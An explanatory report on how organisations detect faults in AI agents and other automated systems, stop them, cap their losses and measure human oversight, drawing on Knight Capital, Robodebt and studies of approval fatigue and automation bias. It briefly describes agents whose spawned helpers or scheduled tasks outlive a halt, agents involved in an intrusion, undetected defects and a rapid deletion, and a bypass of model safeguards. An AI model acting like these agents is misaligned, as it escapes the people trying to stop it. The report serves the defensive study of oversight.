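Automatic monitors seem to miss more faults in AI services than in other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, not monitors, detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors also raised more false alarms in the AI services (11.0% against 3.8%). The AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate on average. The services were in early development, so their monitoring may have improved since.

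Since a wrong refund looks much like a right one, the retailer needs to measure the results of the agent's work, for example by comparing refunds with the parcels its warehouse has scanned. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a similar check between the orders entering SMARS and those leaving it. Even a crude check would have revealed the failure, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

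Detection also cannot be faster than the data it relies on. According to AWS's documentation, its budgeting tool typically updates its figures every 8 to 12 hours. If a faulty agent starts servers costing $500 an hour just after an update, it can spend $4,000 to $6,000 before the budget shows any of it.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. 56% did not know, and 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes. Knight's 45 minutes would fall within that limit. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

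### Automatic and manual stops

A person deciding whether to stop a system can compare the possible cost of waiting with the cost of stopping. If halting the refund agent costs the retailer $100 a minute in delayed refunds and extra work, and a real fault costs $10,000 a minute, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. The duty manager who spent 12 minutes making sure waited for far more certainty than the decision required.

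The retailer can do this calculation in advance and give the manager a rule, such as to stop the agent whenever refunds exceed three times the usual number for ten minutes, and investigate afterwards. The manager does not have to know the cause before stopping the agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 intrusion without knowing where they had come from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

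A manual stop still needs somebody to use it. Perez, a law professor, describes an accident in February 2026 in which a man became caught in an escalator near Boston. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though all of them had the authority to press it, and the man later died.

The retailer could connect the alarm directly to the stop. This would remove the 12 minutes spent deciding and the 3 minutes spent shutting down, saving $150,000 per incident, or $75,000 a year if a runaway fault occurs once every two years. A false alarm that halts the agent for 20 minutes costs $2,000, so the automatic stop is worth having if it wrongly halts the agent no more than about three times a month.

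False alarms do much more harm if the response is irreversible. The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* quotes a customer who saw the false estimates, panicked and "destroyed everything on this account". An automatic program could make the same mistake. AWS lets customers connect a budget to a rule that blocks new servers, and the false estimates could have triggered such rules. A pause is therefore a better automatic response than a deletion, and a person should be able to lift it quickly once the alarm proves false.

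The retailer can also set two thresholds, so that a moderate rise in refunds alerts the manager and an extreme one halts payments at once.

### Stopping all of it or part of it

A full halt is simpler, and staff can order it before they know which part has failed, but a partial halt keeps the rest of the business running. SMARS normally handled perhaps a tenth of Knight's trading, so disconnecting it alone would have left most of the firm's business untouched. But staff first had to recognise that SMARS was the source, and the shared account made that difficult. If staff cannot identify the faulty part within a few minutes, they should stop everything that might contain it.

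Partial halts also depend on records made beforehand. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Fully halting an AI agent may not stop all the work it has started. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, warns that an agent may already have passed work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or started a program that runs by itself. Stopping the agent could even trigger more activity, for instance if another program restarts it automatically. The organisation therefore needs a record of everything the agent has started, kept where the agent cannot alter it. If the record is incomplete, staff may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the faulty part.

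*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent that supervises others should pass on the order to stop when it shuts down. It also proposes a time limit after which an agent left without a supervisor shuts down, and caps on how many agents can run and how much they can do. The time limit works even if the order gets lost, but it has to be short. A refund agent that has lost its supervisor and has an hour left can keep paying refunds for an hour after the manager believes everything has stopped.

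The payment system is a more reliable place to stop the refund agent. If it refuses every request made with the agent's credential or one derived from it, no helper or scheduled task using those credentials can pay anyone. But blocking new actions is not always enough. A rule that stops an agent from starting new servers leaves the existing ones running, and the bill continues to grow.

The main problem with agents may be that nobody has built a way to stop them. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, the missing element was mostly a technical means for agentic systems and mostly the authority to act in cases of economic harm. The 80% may be too high, since news reports can easily omit that someone switched a system off.

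### A safe state and a fallback

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that if the stop mechanism breaks, the system should disconnect by default. Designers can do this by giving the agent a permission that expires every minute unless a separate monitor renews it. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses access within a minute.

Disconnecting a refund agent is safe, but a hospital pump that suddenly stops giving a drug could harm the patient. Perez uses the process plant as an example of a system that operators have to shut down in sequence. At Knight, disconnecting SMARS would have stopped new orders but left the firm with the positions it had already taken. The firm would still have had to cancel any outstanding orders and reduce those positions without moving prices further against itself.

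Organisations need a separate rule for work in progress. The retailer should hold any unpaid refunds that the faulty agent approved, and recheck everything back to the start of the fault, which may be well before the alarm. AWS similarly proposed returning to its last good estimates, even though customers would then have seen no costs after 15 July.

The fallback is how the organisation does the work while the system is off. Suppose the agent normally handles 600 refund requests a day, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each. Three clerks working eight hours can handle 144, so the queue grows by 456 a day. That is tolerable for a day or two. Anthropic's June withdrawal lasted 19 days for most users, until 1 July. In an outage that long, the queue would pass 8,600, and the retailer would have to hire temporary staff or pay small refunds to long-standing customers under a simple rule. A second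 AI agent is a useful fallback only if it does not depend on the same model or the same corrupted order records.

### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart begins as soon as customers notice the stop. At 5.54 a.m. on 17 July, AWS reported that its monitoring showed the billing software producing accurate estimates again, but it decided to check further before resuming. Two hours later it was still investigating and the calculation remained paused. IsDown's record does not include what the checks found, but restarting on the first reading alone would have been risky.

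Before restarting the refund agent, staff should reproduce the fault on a test copy and show that the repair removes it. They should also replay the requests from the hours when the fault was active. One clean run is weak evidence that the repair worked, because a language model may answer the same request differently each time. A fault that affects one request in 100 has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 independent test requests.

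The agent can then return to a small share of customers, with a lower cap and a more sensitive alarm. Perez notes that Anthropic restored access to its models in stages, after training a classifier to block the method that had bypassed their safeguards. If staff cannot find the cause, the retailer should restart the agent only under a cap low enough that the retailer could bear the same fault again.

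The repair should also cover similar faults. In October 2011, ten months before the SMARS failure, Knight mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added a test-data check to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight had not considered whether its controls could prevent wrong orders from its other systems, including SMARS.

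## Judging whether people will override the system

An approval step or a stop button limits a loss only if somebody uses it. How likely people are to use it depends on what the organisation asks them to do. Rejecting one output, such as a refund the agent has proposed, leaves the system running. Halting the system also stops its correct outputs, and whoever halts it has to answer for that.

### What people need for each act

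| | Rejecting one output | Halting the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to check the case before it takes effect | Long enough to act while the organisation can still bear the loss |
| Information independent of the AI | Facts about the case, such as a warehouse scan of the returned parcel | Results across many cases, such as complaints, stock counts or successful appeals |
| Competence | Knowing the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer | Recognising a pattern, and knowing what a stop will do to work in progress |
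| Authority | Usually part of the reviewer's job | Often held by a senior manager who sees few individual cases |
| Protection from blame | For slowing the queue, or for rejecting something that was right | For the cost of a stop that proves unnecessary |

The need for independent information is easy to overlook. If the refund agent's summary lists the shoes as returned and the clerk sees only that summary, the clerk can check the arithmetic but not whether the shoes came back. A clerk who can also see the warehouse scan can catch a mistake about the return.

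Authority also seems to affect how people see the job. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less informed and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one. If an organisation makes someone responsible for approvals but expects every request to go through, that reviewer may be less attentive as well as powerless.

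### A child-welfare hotline with wrong scores

Some of the most encouraging evidence from real work is now old. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call's risk from 1 to 20. Staff decided which calls to investigate. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

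Faulty database queries then fed zeros into some of the calculations, so staff saw some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 calls.

Staff often overrode the wrong scores. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been well chosen. More than half of the investigated calls with too low a score in that range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given the label by mistake.

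These figures don't measure how often staff caught the tool's mistakes, because the recalculated score is only a better prediction and some calls with a mistaken label deserved an investigation anyway. Staff also had the caller's account and the county's records, so someone who ignored the tool completely could have produced much the same pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. Staff did not ignore it completely, because the share of calls they investigated, among those that the recalculated scores put in the mandatory group, rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. But the study could not show whether they were deliberately correcting scores or partly ignoring the tool. Most of the errors in the scores were also small. The staff had learned to do the job without a score, and a newer employee might have relied on it more.

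Staff corrected many individual cases but apparently did not notice the fault itself, so the tool went on producing wrong scores for later callers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can directly measure how often people catch errors by planting the errors themselves. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

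A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. When workers were asked to correct every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Workers sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Errors that leave no visible sign are a particular problem with AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect. When the defect made the automatic checks fail, participants readily identified it. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

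*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support to the idea that these failures come mainly from people with no stake in the work. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, and four did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited them, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it.

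But experts can fail badly too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI rating. The wrong ratings cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

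Reviewers may perform worse at work than in experiments like these. More than half of the figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' test were wrong, but a reviewer at work may see 99 correct outputs for every wrong one and gradually stop checking.

### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

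To test whether users would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve.

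An automatic classifier, a second AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so adding human review after the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. An organisation with two layers of review should measure how many errors the second catches that the first misses, because both may miss the same ones.

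Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the requests with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people probably take more care with a database that their employer depends on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the experiment did not measure how well they do that.

Users examine some decisions more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They presumably reject many of these because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but the rejections show that people do not approve everything by reflex. An organisation could reasonably ask for approval only on decisions that deserve a few minutes' thought.

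People can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent.

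That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how many errors users catch. Users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can also interrupt only if they are watching and the action takes long enough, so nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

Heavy use of agents may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review studies that link long use of automated systems to lost skill and reduced vigilance. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their knowledge of the work. The retailer could help preserve its clerks' knowledge by having them decide a few refunds each week without seeing the agent's answer. Their decisions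 would also provide an independent check on the agent.

### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 85% of those 20 errors lets 3 through, while one who catches 30% lets 14 through, yet the company records both reviewers' work as "human approval of every action".

Reviewers also reject correct actions. Assume each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the 1,980 correct refunds, a wrong refund costs $200, and a wrongful rejection costs $20 in complaints and extra work. Each check takes one minute of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

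| Per day | Reviewer catches 85% | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 17 | 6 |
| Errors let through | 3 | 14 |
| Loss avoided | $3,400 | $1,200 |
| Correct refunds wrongly rejected | about 40 | about 40 |
| Cost of wrongful rejections | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of reviewers' time | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Net gain or loss | $1,600 gain | $600 loss |

With the weaker reviewer, the retailer would be better off without review, relying on its daily cap. It could also send people only the refunds that are most likely to be wrong or that would cost the most if they were.

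Wrongful overrides can outnumber useful ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one figure looked wrong but was right under a technical accounting rule, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. A high rejection rate is therefore no better proof of good oversight than a low one, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct advice.

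### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

To measure a catch rate, the retailer can slip refunds it knows are wrong into the reviewers' ordinary queue. They should look like real requests and arrive at all hours, including the end of a long shift. A separate part of the payment system should keep a list of them and block payment for any that a reviewer approves. Anthropic kept its test from causing real harm by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it.

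Five planted errors a day would barely change the reviewers' work and provide 100 in 20 working days. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100, the true rate probably lies between about 50% and 70%. With only 20 planted errors, the same catch rate would give a range of roughly 40% to 80%, which is too wide to tell a useful control from a poor one.

The kind of planted error matters as much as the number. With the catch rates from Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would score 82% on a test made up only of swapped digits. If four-fifths of the real errors required an understanding of the rules, they would catch about 41%. The retailer should therefore base its planted errors on past failures, add some that its staff consider likely but have not yet seen, and report a rate for each kind. Large errors also need their own rate, because a reviewer who catches every $20 mistake but misses a $5,000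 one has done little to limit severity.

A check on real cases shows whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose reviewers reject 6 real errors a day, and a careful second look at 1,000 approved refunds finds 7 that were wrong. At about 2,000 approvals a day, that implies about 14 missed errors, so the reviewers catch around 6 in 20, or 30%. If they caught 85% of the planted errors, the planted errors were too easy to spot. The team doing the second look should also recheck a sample of rejected refunds to count the wrongful overrides.

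Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Managers should use the results to change the workload, the screen or the information on it before they judge individuals. Reviewers who fear punishment for a missed error can protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, which will harm the retailer's customers.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

When people miss a system's errors, the damage is greater if others were relying on them to catch those errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that most research shows people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode their risk assessment tools, but frequently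 to detain defendants whom the tools had recommended for release.

Green also claims that such policies give flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency that would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm decide cases can adopt it if a human has the final say. When something goes wrong, that human gets the blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

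Green would still allow human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. If an algorithm needs constant correction, Green would have the agency improve or abandon it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the evidence as mixed and point to cases where operators did spot a system's errors. They argue that oversight reduces risk when the person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job properly. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may lack that control because the work is too dull for any normal person to keep paying attention. Kasneci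 and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly warn that human review can be nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

These conditions answer the claim that oversight cannot work, but an organisation can assert that it meets all four without checking. Gaube and colleagues come closer to a test by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence before deployment. A measured catch rate would supply much of the evidence on whether people will reject single outputs, but it would not settle Green's other objection, that some systems would be unjust even if they made no errors. A good catch rate also does not show that anyone would halt the system.

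### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used rule-based automation rather than AI, ran for more than four years after government lawyers had identified its central fault. The software compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the software divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights.

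Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The software would assume the person had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and could demand repayment of benefits they had been fully entitled to. Staff had previously done much more to check such cases with employers.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and traced the warnings:

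| When | Warning or decision |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging income in this way is inconsistent with the law |
| 2015 | The government approves the scheme on the basis of papers that leave out the legal problem |
| Early 2017 | Recipients, journalists and frontline staff report false debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal reject debts based on averaging; the government does not appeal, and the scheme continues |
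| 2018 | An outside law firm gives draft advice that the practice is unlawful, and the department never has it finalised |
| November 2019 | With a test case in the Federal Court, the government stops raising debts from averaging alone |

A member of staff could correct one person's debt once payslips arrived, and a tribunal could set one aside, but only ministers and the heads of the two departments responsible could stop the scheme. They had plenty of time, and the information existed inside their departments. But stopping would have meant giving up promised savings and admitting that the government had taken money unlawfully. The Commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman about the earlier legal advice, so an outside check that might have forced the government to address the scheme's legality in 2017 did not do so.

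When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had to repay the roughly A$751 million it had collected on these debts, and it also paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The harm went beyond money, and the Commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

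Robodebt's unlawful debts grew by roughly A$1 million a day, while Knight Capital lost about US$10 million a minute and needed a stop within minutes. A faster alarm or a better stop button would have made no difference to Robodebt, because the problem was detected before launch and the decision to stop took almost five years. Each debt also looked ordinary, so a limit on unusually large demands would have let most of them through.

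Robodebt shows that institutions can fail to override a system as thoroughly as individuals can. Green's proposal might have helped, because a published justification would have had to explain the legal basis for averaging, but this would have depended on officials disclosing the advice they had.

### Turning rejections into a halt

A reviewer who catches too few errors to protect individual customers can still help to reveal a wider fault. In the retailer's case, the reviewer who catches 30% of errors rejects about 6 errors and 40 correct refunds on a normal day, a total of 46. If a fault raises the number of errors from 20 to 200, the same reviewer rejects about 60 errors and 36 correct refunds, a total of 96. The doubling in rejections is visible even if nobody recognises the fault in any single case.

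The retailer could set a rule that when rejections reach twice their usual number, the agent pauses until someone has examined a sample. The decision to halt would then not depend on a manager who may fear the consequences. The Allegheny County hotline might have found its faulty scores sooner if it had counted how often staff overrode them and looked at what those cases had in common.

The count will not rise if the fault produces errors that reviewers cannot recognise. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors on average may catch almost none of that kind. The organisation should therefore also count signs of error from outside the review, such as complaints and successful appeals. Those figures should go to someone who has the authority to suspend the system and did not propose it, because in Robodebt many warnings went to people who would have had to admit their own mistake.

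## Estimating how much loss the controls prevent

The Knight Capital, Citigroup and Robodebt failures are unusually well documented, but three cases are too few to show how much loss a stop or a cap usually prevents. Estimating that would require comparing many similar incidents with and without the control, and no such comparison seems to exist for AI systems. The closest substitutes are a count of stops in public incident reports, a calculation of what agents' mistakes might cost, and older research on bank losses.

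### Stops in 1,213 reported incidents

Perez's count, the broadest, draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read up to eight reports on every incident without seeing the other's answers. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez dropped 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm.

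| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or other public authority | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

The models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop would have been possible in about 60%. Chance alone could produce much of the first figure, because two coders who each answered "nothing" at random 80% of the time would agree on most incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop was possible. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules written in advance, then rechecked 24 difficult cases on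 which the models had agreed and changed five of them.

The finding that most incidents had no stop holds up fairly well despite these doubts. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop.

The reasons for the missing stops are less certain. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez attributes 506 of these to a lack of legal or institutional authority and 126 to a lack of technology. This fits Perez's separate finding that only seven of forty AI governance instruments contain binding requirements to stop a system. But under the coding rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those 331 cases, legal gaps would outnumber technical ones by only 175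 to 126.

Among agentic systems, by contrast, technical gaps outnumber legal ones 30 to 5. But Perez's definition of agentic includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which account for 23 of the 30 technical gaps. Only six involved software agents, too few to show what an agent that issues refunds or edits databases usually lacks.

A bigger problem is that some incidents never reach the database. If a cap blocks a run of wrong refunds, no customer complains and no newspaper writes about it, so the controls that work best are the least likely to appear in the data. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah recommend working out how far unreported incidents could change a finding. If the database holds half of all incidents, the true share of incidents with a stop could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. If it holds a tenth, the range is 2% to 92%.

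Even a complete count would not measure severity, because a quick stop counts the same as a very late one. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts, Robodebt ran for more than four years, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, but all three count as stopped. It is also hard to decide what counts as a stop. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child, because the harm was already complete.

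Comparing the losses in stopped and unstopped incidents would not show how much loss the controls prevent, because authorities are more likely to step in when the harm is severe. The stopped incidents could easily have the larger average loss, which would make stopping look harmful.

### Putting a price on an agent's actions

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu and colleagues have no real insurance claims to work from, so they calculate losses from an agent's trace, the log of each step it took.

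The method gives every action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. Reading a file scores 0, deleting something that staff can restore scores 0.7, completing a payment scores 0.9 and deleting something permanently scores 1. The method multiplies this score by a weighted sum of four others, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk, however wide its reach. The first of the four is reach, or "blast radius", which the method estimates from how many files, records or services the action affects. The others cover uncertainty, the action's position in the task, and how clearly the damage could be traced to the agent from the log.

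The score for the whole run gives 60% weight to the average score of all actions and 40% to the average of the worst fifth, so that many safe actions do not mask a dangerous one. A formula converts this score into a probability of loss. The expected claim depends on that probability, the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance.

In one example, an agent takes ten actions to fix how a program reads dates, and the ninth changes a live database without a trial run. That step accounts for nearly all the risk. With $29,200 at stake, the calculated loss is $6,453. But the example bases this figure on only the worst action, while the method's rule is to use the worst fifth, which here is two actions. Following that rule would give a loss of about $3,800.

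The researchers then applied the method to 1,000 real traces of coding agents and compared several ways of deciding when to intervene. The last column is CVaR95, the average loss in the 5% of runs with the largest losses.

| Policy | Runs interrupted | CVaR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Set an accurate premium and do not intervene | None | About $11,000 |
| Intervene on every deletion, database action or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
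| Follow the recommendations of a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

Accurate pricing left tail losses unchanged, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer. Intervening under the last rule cut tail losses by 72%. This rule also interrupted less often than a blanket ban on dangerous types of action, because it allowed deletions that put little at risk.

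These losses are hypothetical. The agents were repairing software, and the researchers assigned each run a type of customer, from a read-only user with $2,000 of assets on average to a financial operation with $250,000. The loss for each run is also an expected value, so a 1% chance of losing $1 million counts as $10,000. The tail of a loss distribution built from these averages will understate the worst outcomes.

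The program also calculates the savings by rule, multiplying the expected loss by a fixed "control effect" for each type of customer. If that effect is 80%, review can reduce the calculated tail loss by up to 80%, even if real reviewers perform like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let 86% of dangerous commands through.

An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. This supports the way the rules classify actions but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, does not confirm the dollar amounts. In the main check against real outcomes, the score did modestly better than guessing. Given a failed run and a successful one, it ranked the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

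The 72% is therefore best treated as a model output. The difference between pricing and prevention is more reliable because it does not depend on the dollar figures.

### When many agents fail together

An insurer normally relies on numbers. With enough customers, one firm's bad year offsets another's good one, and the average claim becomes predictable. This stops working when a single fault can hit every customer at once, such as a bad update to a model they all use. Let q be the chance of that shared failure in a year, μ₀ the average claim in an ordinary year and μ₁ the average claim in a year with the failure. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim does not shrink to zero but approaches:

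q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms. Each year there is a 2% chance of a shared failure, which raises the average claim from $1,000 to $50,000. The expected claim is $1,980 per firm, so premiums set at that level would bring in about $20 million. In a year with a shared failure, the insurer owes $500 million. Signing up more firms will not reduce the standard deviation of the average claim below $6,860.

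Halving the chance of the shared failure would lower the standard deviation to about $4,900, but the bad year would still cost $500 million. If a hard limit instead held each firm's average loss in that year to $10,000, the standard deviation would fall to $1,260 and the bad year would cost $100 million. The limit has to work without the shared model; otherwise it may fail at the same time.

This is a realistic worry because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. The same problem applies within a single organisation. If a bank runs fifty agents on one model, having many agents protects it far less than it might assume, and it should work out what would happen if all fifty failed in the same hour.

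### What studies of bank losses add

For decades, banks have recorded losses from failed processes, people and systems as operational risk losses. Research on these losses treats their number and size separately, though it is not about AI.

In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011) examined the frequency of publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and traced most of the losses to a breakdown of internal control. The firms that suffered losses tended to be younger and more complex, and to have higher credit risk. Their earlier version, *The Determinants of Operational Losses* (2008), covered 1,159 losses at 157 firms up to 2003. In that sample, losses were more frequent at firms with more debt and more volatile share prices, which would make sense if firms short of money spend less on control.

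The 2008 paper found that when losses occurred, they were larger in economic downturns. *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment* (Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov, 2020) found a similar result in data that large banks report to their supervisors. The largest losses became more frequent and more severe in bad economic conditions.

The first finding concerns why losses occur, so it doesn't prove that better controls make them smaller. It is also affected by hindsight, because almost any internal fraud looks like a control breakdown afterwards, and the study of past losses leaves out breakdowns that caused no loss. The severity findings concern the economy, which banks don't control.

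Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, come closer to measuring controls. They built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. Those that scored highly in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later caused the financial crisis. This result concerns how much risk banks took on before anything went wrong, and cautious banks may have chosen both a strong risk function and safer assets. *Operational Risk and Risk Management Quality* (Abdymomunov and Mihov, 2017) examines the association between losses and the overall quality of risk management. Such an association would also leave open which control made the difference, which an AI risk manager needs to know when choosing between a cap and a second reviewer.

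Many banks assumed that operational losses were independent of one another. In the 2008 paper, Chernobai and colleagues tested a model in which losses were independent once it had accounted for each firm's condition and the state of the economy. Some types of loss, including internal fraud, still clustered more than the model predicted. If losses cluster among separate banks with separate staff, agents that share a model, a database or a login are unlikely to fail independently.

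### How insurers use evidence about controls

Most insurers probably make little use of evidence about AI controls so far. Trout and colleagues, who include people from several insurers, report that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent" cover, meaning existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that were never priced for it. An insurer that has not priced the risk has no reason to charge less to a firm that has tested its ability to stop an AI system.

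Some insurers exclude AI losses. Others cover them explicitly, either by adding to an existing policy, as AXA XL does for generative AI, or through a separate product. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that underwriters should ask what authority an agent has, what controls and approvals apply before it acts, and which systems it can change. Zhu expects an agent's autonomy to affect both the frequency and size of claims.

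Hard limits suit this kind of underwriting well. If the retailer can prove that its payment system refuses refunds above $100,000 a day, the insurer knows the most the agent can pay out in a day, even without claims data. A human approval step sets no such maximum, so the insurer would need to know how often reviewers catch bad refunds and whether that rate holds under difficult conditions.

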